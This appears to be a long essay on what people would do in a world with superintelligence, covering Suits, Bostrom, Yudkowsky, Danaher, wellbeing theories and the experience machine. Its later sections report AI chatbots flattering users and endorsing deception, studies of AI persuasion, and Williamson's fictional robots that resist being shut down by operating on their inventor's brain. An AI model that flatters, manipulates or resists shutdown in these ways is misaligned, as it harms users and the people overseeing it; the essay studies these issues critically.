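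Aguirre's plan has a better chance because governments can enforce parts of it. Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspecting them would intrude on people much less than Bostrom's freedom tags would. But a fixed limit on computing power would slowly lose its effect as researchers learned to build more capable AI with the same chips, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or find a better measure.

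States would also have to resist cheating on an agreement to build only tools. Aguirre argues that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because the country that built it first would lose control of it. A government that believed this would want to stop its own project as much as its rival's, so an agreement could hold without much trust. But one that expected its superintelligence to stay obedient would have a reason to cheat. Progress on making machines obey could therefore make the agreement harder to keep, unless governments had already agreed on who would give the orders.

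## What people would do, and whether augmenting them would help

A society could control its machines and share their output fairly, yet still leave its members with nothing to do that anyone needed. Keeping machines as tools would not prevent this, because even an obedient machine makes a person unnecessary if it does their job better. The Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels meets every demand of its citizens except the wish not to feel useless. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what could replace being useful.

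### Suits's utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave his answer in a dialogue, *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its hero is the Grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food, and starves when winter comes. To defend him, Suits needed to say what a game is. Ludwig Wittgenstein had claimed that games have nothing essential in common (Research Outreach). Suits replied that playing a game is "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

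Golf is a simple example. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there. The rules require hitting it with a club, which is much less efficient, but the golfer accepts them because without them there would be no golf. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits remarks that outside games, people consider it irrational to put unnecessary obstacles in their own way.

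In Suits's utopia, machines read people's minds and build a house as soon as somebody thinks of one. The legal philosopher John Danaher sets out the consequences on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). People do only what they value for its own sake, since they never have to do anything to get something else. They would be bored if nothing took effort, but the machines have removed every natural obstacle, so they have to choose artificial ones. A woman who builds her own house with a hammer, when a machine would build it at once, is therefore playing a game, even if she doesn't call it one. Danaher calls such activities games by default, to distinguish them from designed games such as chess.

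Suits concluded that playing games is the ideal of human existence. This goes too far, because some things people value for their own sake involve no obstacle. Two friends who talk all evening are not turning down a quicker way to get something. But he may be right that, if people needed nothing, most of the difficulty in their lives would have to come from games.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that nobody today can imagine Suits' utopia well enough to have a reason to want it. Suits wanted people to start designing utopia's games at once, but gave little idea of what they would be like. He says nobody in utopia is harmed or wronged, which Yorke thinks excludes boxing and Diplomacy, a board game that players win by deceiving each other. The games also can't be boring, which Yorke thinks rules out tic-tac-toe, because players can solve it; Snakes and Ladders,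 because it is pure chance; and even chess, because people would have endless time to study it.

Danaher answers most of these objections in Philosophical Disquisitions. Good enough medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, and a bluff is hardly a lie when all the players expect bluffing. A game that becomes dull after some years of study was still worth playing if there is another to move on to. He is less confident that people would ever feel free of need, since they easily turn wants into needs and might compete for status as urgently as their ancestors competed for food.

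Suits himself raised a more serious problem. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper describes two inhabitants of utopia who grow tired of leisure. John Striver takes up carpentry, and William Seeker does research on questions that the computers have already answered. Both are content until they decide that a life of nothing but games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves, and then other people, that houses built by hand are better and that the old scientific problems need solving again. People come to see the computers as enemies and ban them. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are essential to survival, and sees games as a way to pass the time between serious tasks.

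The Grasshopper thinks these people are deceiving themselves, but once they have banned the machines they are right that their work is needed, because nobody will have a house unless somebody builds it. They have made themselves useful again by bringing back need. This seems to work, but it harms other people. If the ban covers medicine, a sick child has to wait for Seeker to rediscover the cure.

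*Utopia and the meaning of life* interprets Suits's utopia in *The Grasshopper* as a way to show which life is most worth living now, rather than as a forecast. In that life, people look for challenges for their own sake. Even on this reading, the story leaves a doubt about whether games can replace work, because a challenge was not enough for Striver, who also wanted somebody to need the house.

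### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what the point of living would be if people had developed superintelligence safely and used it well. He works up to his hardest case in steps.

In a post-scarcity society everyone has plenty of material goods, though some things, such as places at Oxford or Harvard, stay scarce by nature, as Daniel Smith points out in a blog for the Times of Israel. In a post-work society, machines also do the jobs. Smith observes that Bill Gates already doesn't need to work, but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental society he wouldn't have to do either, because tiny robots would clean his teeth and keep his muscles in shape. In the last stage, which Bostrom calls a plastic utopia, human nature can be reshaped too. Arena Magazine describes people there changing their bodies, abilities, emotions and desires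 with a thought or a pill.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and regards it as the easier problem. His remedy is a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that shares the book's title, *Deep Utopia*. Schools would prepare children for art, sport, conversation, nature and good food instead of for jobs. Some paid jobs might survive. The writer Calum Chace mentions Bostrom's suggestion that customers might insist on a conscious person for certain work, though conscious machines could do that work too.

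Deep redundancy is the loss of a reason to make an effort even in one's free time. Much of what people do in their free time serves a further purpose, such as exercising to be healthy or studying to know things. A machine could instead condition their bodies while they slept or write the knowledge directly into their brains. People who enjoy running could still run, but their health would no longer be a reason to do it.

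Bostrom's most uncomfortable example is parenting, which parents think of as something they do for the child. Arena Magazine describes the AI nanny he imagines as emotionally responsive and "flawed in all the right ways". If the child would be better off with the nanny, a father who insists on raising the child himself is putting his own wish to be needed ahead of the child's good. Chace adds that even if parents still raised their children, this would take up only a small part of a very long life.

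The father can reply that his child benefits from being loved by him in particular, which no nanny can provide. This is a good reply if children still care who raised them. But he could also give his child that benefit by spending time together while the nanny does most of the work.

### Five defences against having no purpose

Bostrom offers what he calls five rings of defence, some of which The Independent illustrates. In order, they are roughly these:

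1. Pleasure. Machines could make people feel wonderful without the damage that drugs do.
2. Richer experience. People with enhanced minds could take their pleasure in beauty and truth that nobody can appreciate now.
3. Activities that people value for their own sake, such as walking or playing music.
4. Artificial purposes, which people adopt in order to have something to strive for, such as climbing Everest.
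5. Social and cultural ties, which can give someone a task that only they can carry out.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains the first defence as a limit on how bad things could get. Nobody in a plastic utopia has to feel bored or feel that life is meaningless, because a machine could supply even the feeling of meaning. People recoil from artificial bliss partly because the nearest thing they know is drug use. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a walk in the woods at sunrise with the joy they felt when their first child was born. But people may still object that such feelings are unearned or false, as many do to Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give users any experience they wanted.

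The second defence answers part of that objection, since someone who loves a great poem for what is in it is responding to something real. Bostrom is unsure, though, whether a person who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. He suggests that people could learn to care about finer differences. He also points out that some pleasures renew themselves. A cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as the one they had a century earlier.

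Artificial purposes are what Suits calls games. Alexander notes that climbers can already hire a helicopter to the summit, and that this hardly spoils the climb for those who go on foot. People who want their efforts to matter to someone else are harder to satisfy. Bostrom proposes that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs the mountain, so that the climber prevents that sadness. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and thinks a team playing for a community that cares about the result would be a more natural case.

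The fifth defence seems the most promising, because another person's wish can specify who has to fulfil it. If a woman wants her grandchildren to remember her, a machine cannot do it for them. The Independent gives the example of making a present by hand for someone. A machine could knit a better scarf, but it would not be one the recipient's brother had made. These purposes are also not artificial, since nobody invented them to give people something to do. But they depend on people continuing to care who does things for them, and a society that can redesign its members' desires could unintentionally remove that concern.

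Bostrom also questions whether a meaningful life requires usefulness. As Hammerton explains the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, people in deep utopia would lack an important source of meaning because they could no longer produce much value. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more time for it than anyone has now. His reply fits some lives well, such as that of a monk who spends fifty years in contemplation. The monk produces little, and many people would call his life meaningful, though he might say that his contemplation also pleases God.

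### What the reviewers doubt

Bostrom suggests that great pleasure could make up for a loss of meaning. Hammerton thinks this optimism most needs a way to weigh one against the other, which Bostrom does not give, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange is worth it. Bostrom also does not defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a reviewer who complains more bluntly that Bostrom builds up the question for more than 400 pages and then runs out of time. This is a fair criticism of the book as an answer, but authors can still use Bostrom's list of five defences to say which ones their own utopia relies on.

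Alexander doubts that sport, one of Bostrom's sources of purpose, would survive complete knowledge. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly how much talent a person has or which training is best. If a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and training plan exactly what they would lift in two years, a contest would show only who had missed the fewest sessions. In a society of people with artificial bodies, the competitor with the best body would win, and much of the contest would become arguments about the rules. Religion, another of Bostrom's sources, might lose its faith and mystery if superintelligent people could work out which religion was true.

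The point about sport is weaker for games in which players respond to each other. People would still watch a football match even if a computer had calculated the odds to several decimal places, as they do now when one team is the clear favourite. Players could also agree to use similar bodies, as drivers in some racing competitions use similar cars.

Alexander is most interested in Bostrom's passing suggestion that there could be zones where utopia is suspended. A climber who wanted real danger could go to a mountain where no machine would rescue her. Alexander asks what should happen if she falls and calls for help. Rescuing her would mean the danger was never quite real, but refusing would mean letting her die for the sake of a hobby. He also complains that none of the several stories Bostrom wrote for the book is set in deep utopia. Such a story would have tested whether readers could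 recognise the inhabitants as happy people with something at stake.

The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) argues that Bostrom worries about purpose because he and his readers belong to a rich Western culture that values accomplishment, and notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who lived for millions of years might stop caring about it. That is possible, but the first people to enter such a world would bring their present values, and anyone describing that world has to persuade them, not their remote successors.

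### Yudkowsky's fun theory

Yudkowsky considered the same problem in a series of essays in 2008 and 2009 on what he called "fun theory". He asked how much fun there is to have and whether people who lived for a very long time would run out of it. He thought that most utopias sound dull because their authors only remove problems. A good future, in his view, should replace bad problems with better ones, just as finishing one level of a computer game leads to a more interesting level.

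In Yudkowsky's account, a challenge stays enjoyable only while it teaches something new. After enough games of tic-tac-toe, a player understands the whole game, and further games teach nothing more. Harder games last longer, but a mind of fixed size will eventually learn all it can from them. He concluded that people who live long enough will need to become gradually more intelligent so that there is always something just beyond their reach. Bostrom's tea drinker is a reasonable counterexample for some pleasures, though perhaps not for a whole life.

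Yudkowsky also thought that people should live largely by their own strength. He preferred that a superintelligence change the background rules of the world, almost like a new set of natural laws, rather than step in to grant wishes. People could then plan within those rules and take credit for what they did. But a machine that could help and chooses not to has decided how much people should struggle. Someone whose marriage is failing may not care that she would learn more by mending it without advice. Yudkowsky's proposal is easier to accept if people can choose how much help they get, but then those who want to live by their own strength have to keep refusing help that their neighbours accept.

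### Achievement gaps

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, examine what people lose when a machine takes over only part of their job. They judge an achievement by four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how far the person brought it about, rather than luck
- what it cost the person in effort, time or training
- how voluntarily the person did it

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation usually damages the first three. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route contributes less than one who plans the route. People who maintain machines resemble a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't play in it. Even people who direct a machine may achieve less. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, could not claim credit for its best moves, which surprised them too. Danaher and Nyholm call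 the result an achievement gap.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses. Employers could give workers more independence and companionship, or leave them some distinctive part of the product, such as carving a pattern on machine-made furniture. People could take more pride in what a team does together, or look for achievement outside work. They admit that independence, companionship and pride in a team may mean little to somebody whose own task is trivial or marginal, and that machines might create the same gaps in people's hobbies.

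Automation can also create chances for achievement. An amateur astronomer whose software sorts through thousands of images might discover a comet she would otherwise have missed. Whether people gain or lose overall depends on whether they still do an important part of the work, and a superintelligence would not need the astronomer's help to find the comet.

One of their conditions seems to be a problem for Suits's utopia. They say nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, which is what a game does. But they also think the Go champion Lee Sedol deserved praise for winning, although Go produces nothing of value. The difference may be that the rules of Go create a skill that could not exist without them, while a carpenter who ties one hand behind his back only takes longer to make a table. If so, people in utopia could still achieve things in good games, and machines would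 not prevent this, because using one would break the rules.

### What happened when machines won

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. Danaher and Nyholm recount that Lee announced his retirement in November 2019, saying that even if he became the number one human player, he would no longer be at the top.

The profession as a whole seems to have reacted differently. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choices. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made significantly better moves. They also tried more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were better than new moves used to be. Shin and colleagues compared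 play before and after the programs arrived, so they could not rule out every other cause, and some of the improvement may come from imitating the programs. They did not measure whether players' enjoyment of the game changed.

Chess players have had longer to adjust. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. That number counts accounts, not regular players, and a pandemic and a popular television series helped increase it. Still, after a quarter of a century of losing to computers, people evidently wanted to keep competing against each other.

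These cases bear directly on the claim that games could survive superhuman machines, but they are less relevant to activities that people value for their results. People don't need the result of a chess game, so a better player deprives them only of first place. But a researcher who has spent twenty years on a cancer drug loses the reason for doing the work on learning that a machine has found a better one. Professional players also live in societies where people still have material needs and playing well can earn them a living.

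Early evidence suggests that generative AI can improve people's work on one task but leave them less interested in the next. In four online experiments with 3,562 people, Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) found that participants did better on tasks such as writing when they had help from generative AI. When they moved on to a task without it, the improvement did not last, and they reported less interest in the work and more boredom. The experiments were short and used tasks set by researchers, so they cannot show what years of such help would do.

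The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their team (1933) visited families, collected diaries of how they spent their days, and timed villagers walking down the main street. People had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging borrowers. Men walked slowly and often stopped, while women, who still had households to run, moved faster.

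The villagers of Marienthal lost most of their income along with their work, so their case is weaker evidence that people fall apart without work than it is often taken to be. The families who coped best had somewhat more to live on. The villagers also lost their work suddenly and against their will, while the rest of the country still respected people for having jobs. The women, who still had households to run, are perhaps the most relevant evidence. Their experience suggests that having things to do that other people depend on matters more than having an employer, though in a post-instrumental world machines would run the household too.

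Lottery winners provide a rough comparison, because they gain money without losing their place in society. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players between five and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not fade, though the effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller. This is some evidence that having money without needing to earn it does people no harm. But most winners can keep working, and many do, so they still live among people who need them.

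### Danaher's case for ending work

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes machines in the workplace but fears them almost everywhere else. He defines work as anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, even those who enjoy it, because the system they depend on is unequal and getting worse, for example for drivers who find customers through an app. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he describes students who need part-time jobs to pay for their education, but those jobs are among the easiest to automate. Without them, the students can't afford the training that would let them escape automation.

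Much of Danaher's case for ending work is an argument against having to work. A nurse who loves her patients might keep nearly everything she values about nursing if she no longer needed the wage, but she would lose it if a machine nursed them better. The case is therefore strongest when people can still choose to do the same activities and somebody still benefits, and superintelligence would remove that condition.

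He lists five threats that automation poses outside work. Machines can block achievement, make the world harder to understand, take over people's attention, manipulate or dominate them, and turn them into passive recipients of good things. He illustrates the last with the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which robots feed, entertain and otherwise provide for people who float about a spaceship in chairs and have no influence over what happens.

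Danaher considers two ways to avoid this. In a cyborg utopia, people would merge with technology to remain capable and relevant. In a virtual utopia, they would give up trying to be the most capable beings in the world and spend their lives on activities whose stakes they create themselves. An activity can be virtual in his sense without involving a computer. Chess on a wooden board counts because the players know that its rules are arbitrary, while an online argument with a friend does not, because the friend and the anger are real.

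In the podcast, he gives several reasons for preferring the virtual utopia. People can master skills and treat each other well or badly in games, and they will never run out of games to invent. They could also use simulations to carry out Nozick's plan for many communities without fighting over scarce land. Friendship, family and kindness to neighbours would remain alongside the games.

Danaher's virtual utopia has Striver's problem, since its inhabitants know that nothing outside the game depends on them. Danaher can point to friendship and family, but then those relationships, not the games, make people feel needed. Having both may be enough. Someone could spend the morning on a difficult game and the evening with a sister who would miss her if she did not come.

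### Whether augmented people could keep up

Unlike games, augmentation might let people continue to matter in the outside world. For example, a surgeon with a computer implanted in her brain might be able to outthink a machine that would otherwise outthink her.

People have already tried a form of augmentation in chess. Kasparov promoted contests in which human players could consult computers, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against stronger players who also had machines. For some years a good team of human and computer could beat a computer alone, because each could do something the other could not. As the programs improved, the human partner had less to add, and now a person who overrules a top program is usually making a mistake.

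A brain implant would make the partnership faster but would not change this. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times. The implant could become faster every year, but so could the machines, and they would not be slowed by a brain. Augmented people could keep up only if their brains contributed something that machines lacked, and a superintelligence by definition exceeds people in nearly everything. People might keep some advantage in knowing what they want.

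Danaher doubts that augmentation would be pleasant even if it worked. In the podcast he says that people who now compete for jobs through education would also have to compete through implants, and that only an elite might be able to afford good ones. On present evidence, he thinks, a worker who could outperform a machine would probably be a warehouse worker in a powered suit, which is far from a utopian career. He adds that philosophers spent years debating drugs to enhance the mind, but the drugs brought only minor improvements. Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, reports that he rejects the cyborg utopia because it would keep work and its injustices going. His doubts about the technology are the part of his argument most likely to go out of date, since a superintelligence might design much better implants.

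Augmentation also raises a problem of credit. Suppose an implant does nearly all of a scientist's reasoning, but the ideas feel like her own. By Danaher and Nyholm's second condition, she can claim credit only for what she brought about. If the implant would have made the discovery just as well without her, the achievement gap remains, but it is now between her and the implant.

One could answer that the implant is part of her, just as her visual cortex is, and that painters get credit for their work even though part of their brain did the seeing. This argument is stronger if the implant has developed with her since childhood and been shaped by her experiences than if she bought it last week with more physics built in than she knows herself.

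Augmentation is better used to expand what people can perceive than to help them compete. Danaher admires Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist who has an antenna in his skull that lets him hear colours as vibrations. The antenna gives him a new way to perceive the world, though it doesn't make him more useful to an employer. This supports Bostrom's second defence, and Yudkowsky's hope that growing minds would keep finding new things to enjoy. Such augmentation also suits a plural society, because one person can get an antenna without forcing anyone else to.

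### Whether the person survives the change

The more an enhancement would help a person keep up with machines, the more of that person it has to replace. At some point it becomes unclear whether the person who wanted to keep up still exists.

Philosophers disagree about what makes somebody the same person over time. One view is that a person survives only as long as the same body or brain stays alive, so a person who replaced her brain with a computer would die, even if the computer said it was her. Another view, which goes back to John Locke, is that a person survives through continuity of memory and consciousness. Each day's memories, plans and character follow from those of the day before, and a slow enough change could preserve this continuity even if it eventually replaced every neuron.

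Copies are a problem for the second view. If a computer can continue somebody's mental life, two computers can do so at once, and they cannot both be that person. Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what should matter to people is how closely their later mental lives are connected to their present ones, rather than identity. This connection can be a matter of degree. On his account, someone considering augmentation should ask how much of what she cares about would still be there afterwards.

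An enthusiast for enhancement can say that becoming superintelligent would be like growing up again. A woman of forty shares few memories and hardly any tastes with the child she was at three, yet nobody mourns the child. But children do not choose to grow up, and their parents know the kind of life ahead and can prepare them for it. A person who decided to become a thousand times more intelligent would be choosing for someone whose reasons she could not follow. That mind might care as little about her marriage, her friends and the project she wanted to finish as she does about her old toys.

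Going slowly would help, because she could stop after each step and check whether she still cared about the same things. Yudkowsky favoured gradual improvement for a related reason. But people who went slowly would fall behind machines that improved faster and people who were less careful. This would not matter if they only wanted to learn to hear colours or follow a harder kind of music, but if they wanted to stay useful, the careful would fail first, and those who kept up would be the ones who had preserved the least of their original selves.

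## Whether people's wants would remain their own

People can change their wants knowingly, by redesigning their own minds, but they also pick up wants without noticing from whoever raises them, works with them or talks to them every evening. A superintelligence could take over many of those roles, and might then influence what people want as well as supply it. Everyone might be content because the machine had shaped their wants, as the rulers shape their citizens' wants in *Brave New World*. To say whether anything would be wrong with that, an author needs a view about what makes a life go well for the person living it.

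### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers' answers about what makes a life go well mostly fall into three groups. On mental-state theories, only how a life feels from the inside matters. The best known is hedonism, which counts pleasure and pain. On desire theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want, even if they never find out. On objective-goods theories, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better even for someone who doesn't want or enjoy them.

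Suppose Ines, a piano teacher, is deciding whether to visit her brother Tomas on Sunday. She enjoys his company, she wants to see him, and a close relationship is on nearly every list of objective goods, so all three kinds of theory favour the visit. The theories usually agree today because people tend to want what is good for them and to enjoy getting it, and because nobody can easily provide enjoyment, satisfied wants or objective goods without the other two. A machine that could redesign Ines's surroundings or her mind could easily provide one without the others.

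| What the machine does | How Ines's life feels | Does she get what she wants? | Does she have the objective goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It secretly replaces Tomas with a perfect imitation | As good as before | No, she wants her real brother | No |
| It removes her wish for company and gives her a wish to sort buttons, which it fulfils | As good as before | Yes | No |
| It keeps her in friendships and studies that she neither likes nor wants | Bad | No | Yes, at least on paper |

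A hedonist can't object to the imitation or the buttons on the grounds of Ines's own good. A desire theorist can object to the buttons by counting the wishes she had before the change, but must then explain why those wishes outrank her new ones. Few adults think their lives went badly because they never became the train driver they wanted to be at six. Someone who believes in objective goods can object to both, but has to defend a list of those goods, and in the last row somebody powerful has enforced such a list. Many defenders of these lists would add that a friendship is worth little to a person who does not care about it, so the last row looks worse even on their own theory.

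The choice of a theory of well-being matters more when a superintelligence acts on it. A government that tried to maximise happiness in 1950 could do little except build houses and hospitals, so a slight error in its theory did not matter much. A superintelligence with the same aim could alter people's brains, which may be the easiest way to make them feel good. If it aimed instead to give people what they want, the easiest way may be to make them want less.

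### The experience machine

Nozick devised his experience machine in 1974 as an objection to mental-state theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces the 1989 version, in which users choose their experiences, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and enter for life. They forget having entered, so they think the experiences are real. Friendly aliens run the machines, and anyone may have one, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people.

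Nozick expected most people to refuse a life that would feel better but cut them off from reality. If they do refuse, something besides feeling seems to matter to them, and the best explanation may be that contact with reality is good for a person in itself. This argument would weaken if someone found a better explanation for the refusal.

For *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question of whether people would enter a machine that simulates a life. He told American undergraduates to imagine that their lives so far had taken place in such a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when he gave no details of their real life, 13% when it was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

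De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for things as they are "status quo bias". For example, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites experiments in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other for free, but only about 10% did.

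De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each, so the 13% was three people and the difference between 54% and 50% was one person. Students who chose to leave would also have lost everyone they knew, which is a good reason to stay and not a bias.

The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias towards either option. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014), 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality in Nozick's original case. Another group of about 80 chose for a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% chose the machine for him. In slides from a 2018 workshop, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), he attributes 12 points of the 40-point shift to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to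 removing other distractions. Choosing for a stranger may also have weakened the status quo bias, but the bias still does not seem to explain the whole shift.

Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable than his real one. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) points out that someone can value reality and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. In Cosker-Rowland's survey, Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. But they had to explain their choices, and Cosker-Rowland reports that only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

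Nozick's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Most people seem to think that living in reality counts for something, but many would give it up for a much more pleasant life. They may be more willing to choose pleasure if they can still perceive the world as they do now. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants chose pleasure when it came from a machine, and 53% when it came from a pill that changed their feelings but not their perceptions. A society with superintelligence could offer something much closer to the pill than to Nozick's tank.

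Other people's choices also matter. Weijers asked 140 American online workers whether they should enter a machine in which they would meet only imitations of people, and 42% said yes. He told 101 others that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of this group said yes. If people acted on these answers and each were free to choose, nearly everyone might end up inside, including people who would have preferred that nobody entered, because each person who chose imitation company would leave less real company for everyone else.

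Philosophers have usually thought that the experience machine is not a problem for desire theories, because most people want to live in reality and would not get what they want inside. Bramble (2016) questions this in *The Experience Machine*, partly because a minority do want to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that they would be better off if they did. If a machine could also shape wants, it could turn that minority into a majority before people chose whether to plug in.

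### Wants that adapt to what people can get

People's wants already adapt to their circumstances. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, is named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it forms in this way, by an unconscious process that brings what a person wants into line with what they can get. He distinguished this from deliberate character planning, as when someone who can't afford to travel sets out to learn to love her own city.

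The philosopher Martha Nussbaum showed in *Women and Human Development* (2000) how much injustice such preferences can hide. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme taught them about their rights and conditions elsewhere, they apparently had no sense that anything was wrong. The economist Amartya Sen often cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only 2.5% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half the widowers. A planner who relied on these answers would have prioritised the widowers for medical care.

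"The people who live there would approve" is a weak defence of a utopia, because the society may have shaped them to approve. But not all approval that a society produces is suspect. Most adults are glad that somebody taught them to read, and they would not have this opinion without the teaching. Their approval is plausibly more trustworthy because reading also lets them find out what is wrong with their school. People's approval of their upbringing is some evidence that it was good if it left them better able to reject it, and almost none if it removed that ability.

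Adapting one's wants can also be sensible. A man of fifty who no longer wants to be a professional footballer has not suffered an injustice. Nussbaum distinguishes such cases from the women's with a list of capabilities she thinks everyone is entitled to, such as bodily health and a say in political decisions. This is in effect a list of objective goods, and critics worry that outsiders will use it to overrule women who have thought about their lives and disagree.

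Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach. A superintelligence that could change people's wants directly could produce contentment without putting anything out of reach. It could leave every opportunity open and make sure that nobody wanted to take it. A reformer who looked for missing opportunities, as Nussbaum did with the water supply, would find none.

### Care that removes every risk

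Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes a machine government that goes wrong without breaking its instructions. Robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Underhill, a robot salesman. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They cook, build and clean better than anyone, and in return ask only for control of the property they look after. But to guard people from harm, they forbid cooking, because kitchen knives are dangerous, as well as driving and most sports. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do.

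The humanoids also regard unhappiness as a harm. When their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the computer that controls them, they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and no longer believes he invented them. Underhill sees this and hurriedly assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. At the end of the story he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

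Before any operation, both men are miserable and cannot do what they want, so the humanoids are harming them on every theory of wellbeing. After the operation, Sledge feels fine and gets whatever he now wants, so only someone who believes in objective goods, or who counts his earlier wishes, can say he is worse off. Underhill's lie shows a further problem with asking people whether they are content. If an unhappy answer leads to treatment, everyone will say they are happy, including those the machines have not treated.

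Letting people take only the risks they choose freely would require machines to judge which choices are free. A man who asks for a motorcycle, for example, may be depressed or showing off to a friend. A machine that judged strictly could refuse nearly every request while still claiming to respect people's freedom. A better rule might let adults take any risk that falls mainly on themselves. Some of them will die under this rule, and an author who wants a utopia without Williamson's humanoids should say so openly.

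### What present AI systems do to attachments and opinions

AI systems already influence what people believe and how attached they become to a machine, mostly through ordinary conversation, though nobody can yet operate on people's wants as the humanoids do.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said the update had looked good in trials before its release, partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It thought users' approval might also have helped cause the fault, through training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

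*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised, but a company that kept whichever version of a model its users preferred would gradually make it more flattering without intending to.

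The best evidence on attachment comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The chatbot's design affected how long people used it, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text.

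People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for where they started. But participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The comparison between text and voice is more reliable. Unexpectedly, at the same level of use, people using either voice were less dependent than people using text, though this advantage faded with heavier use. So making the chatbot more human-like did not simply increase attachment. All the differences were small, and most participants started with little emotional dependence. On average, participants became slightly less lonely during the month and socialised less, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, so the season could explain both changes.

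The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In June 2026, researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere released a preprint, since revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

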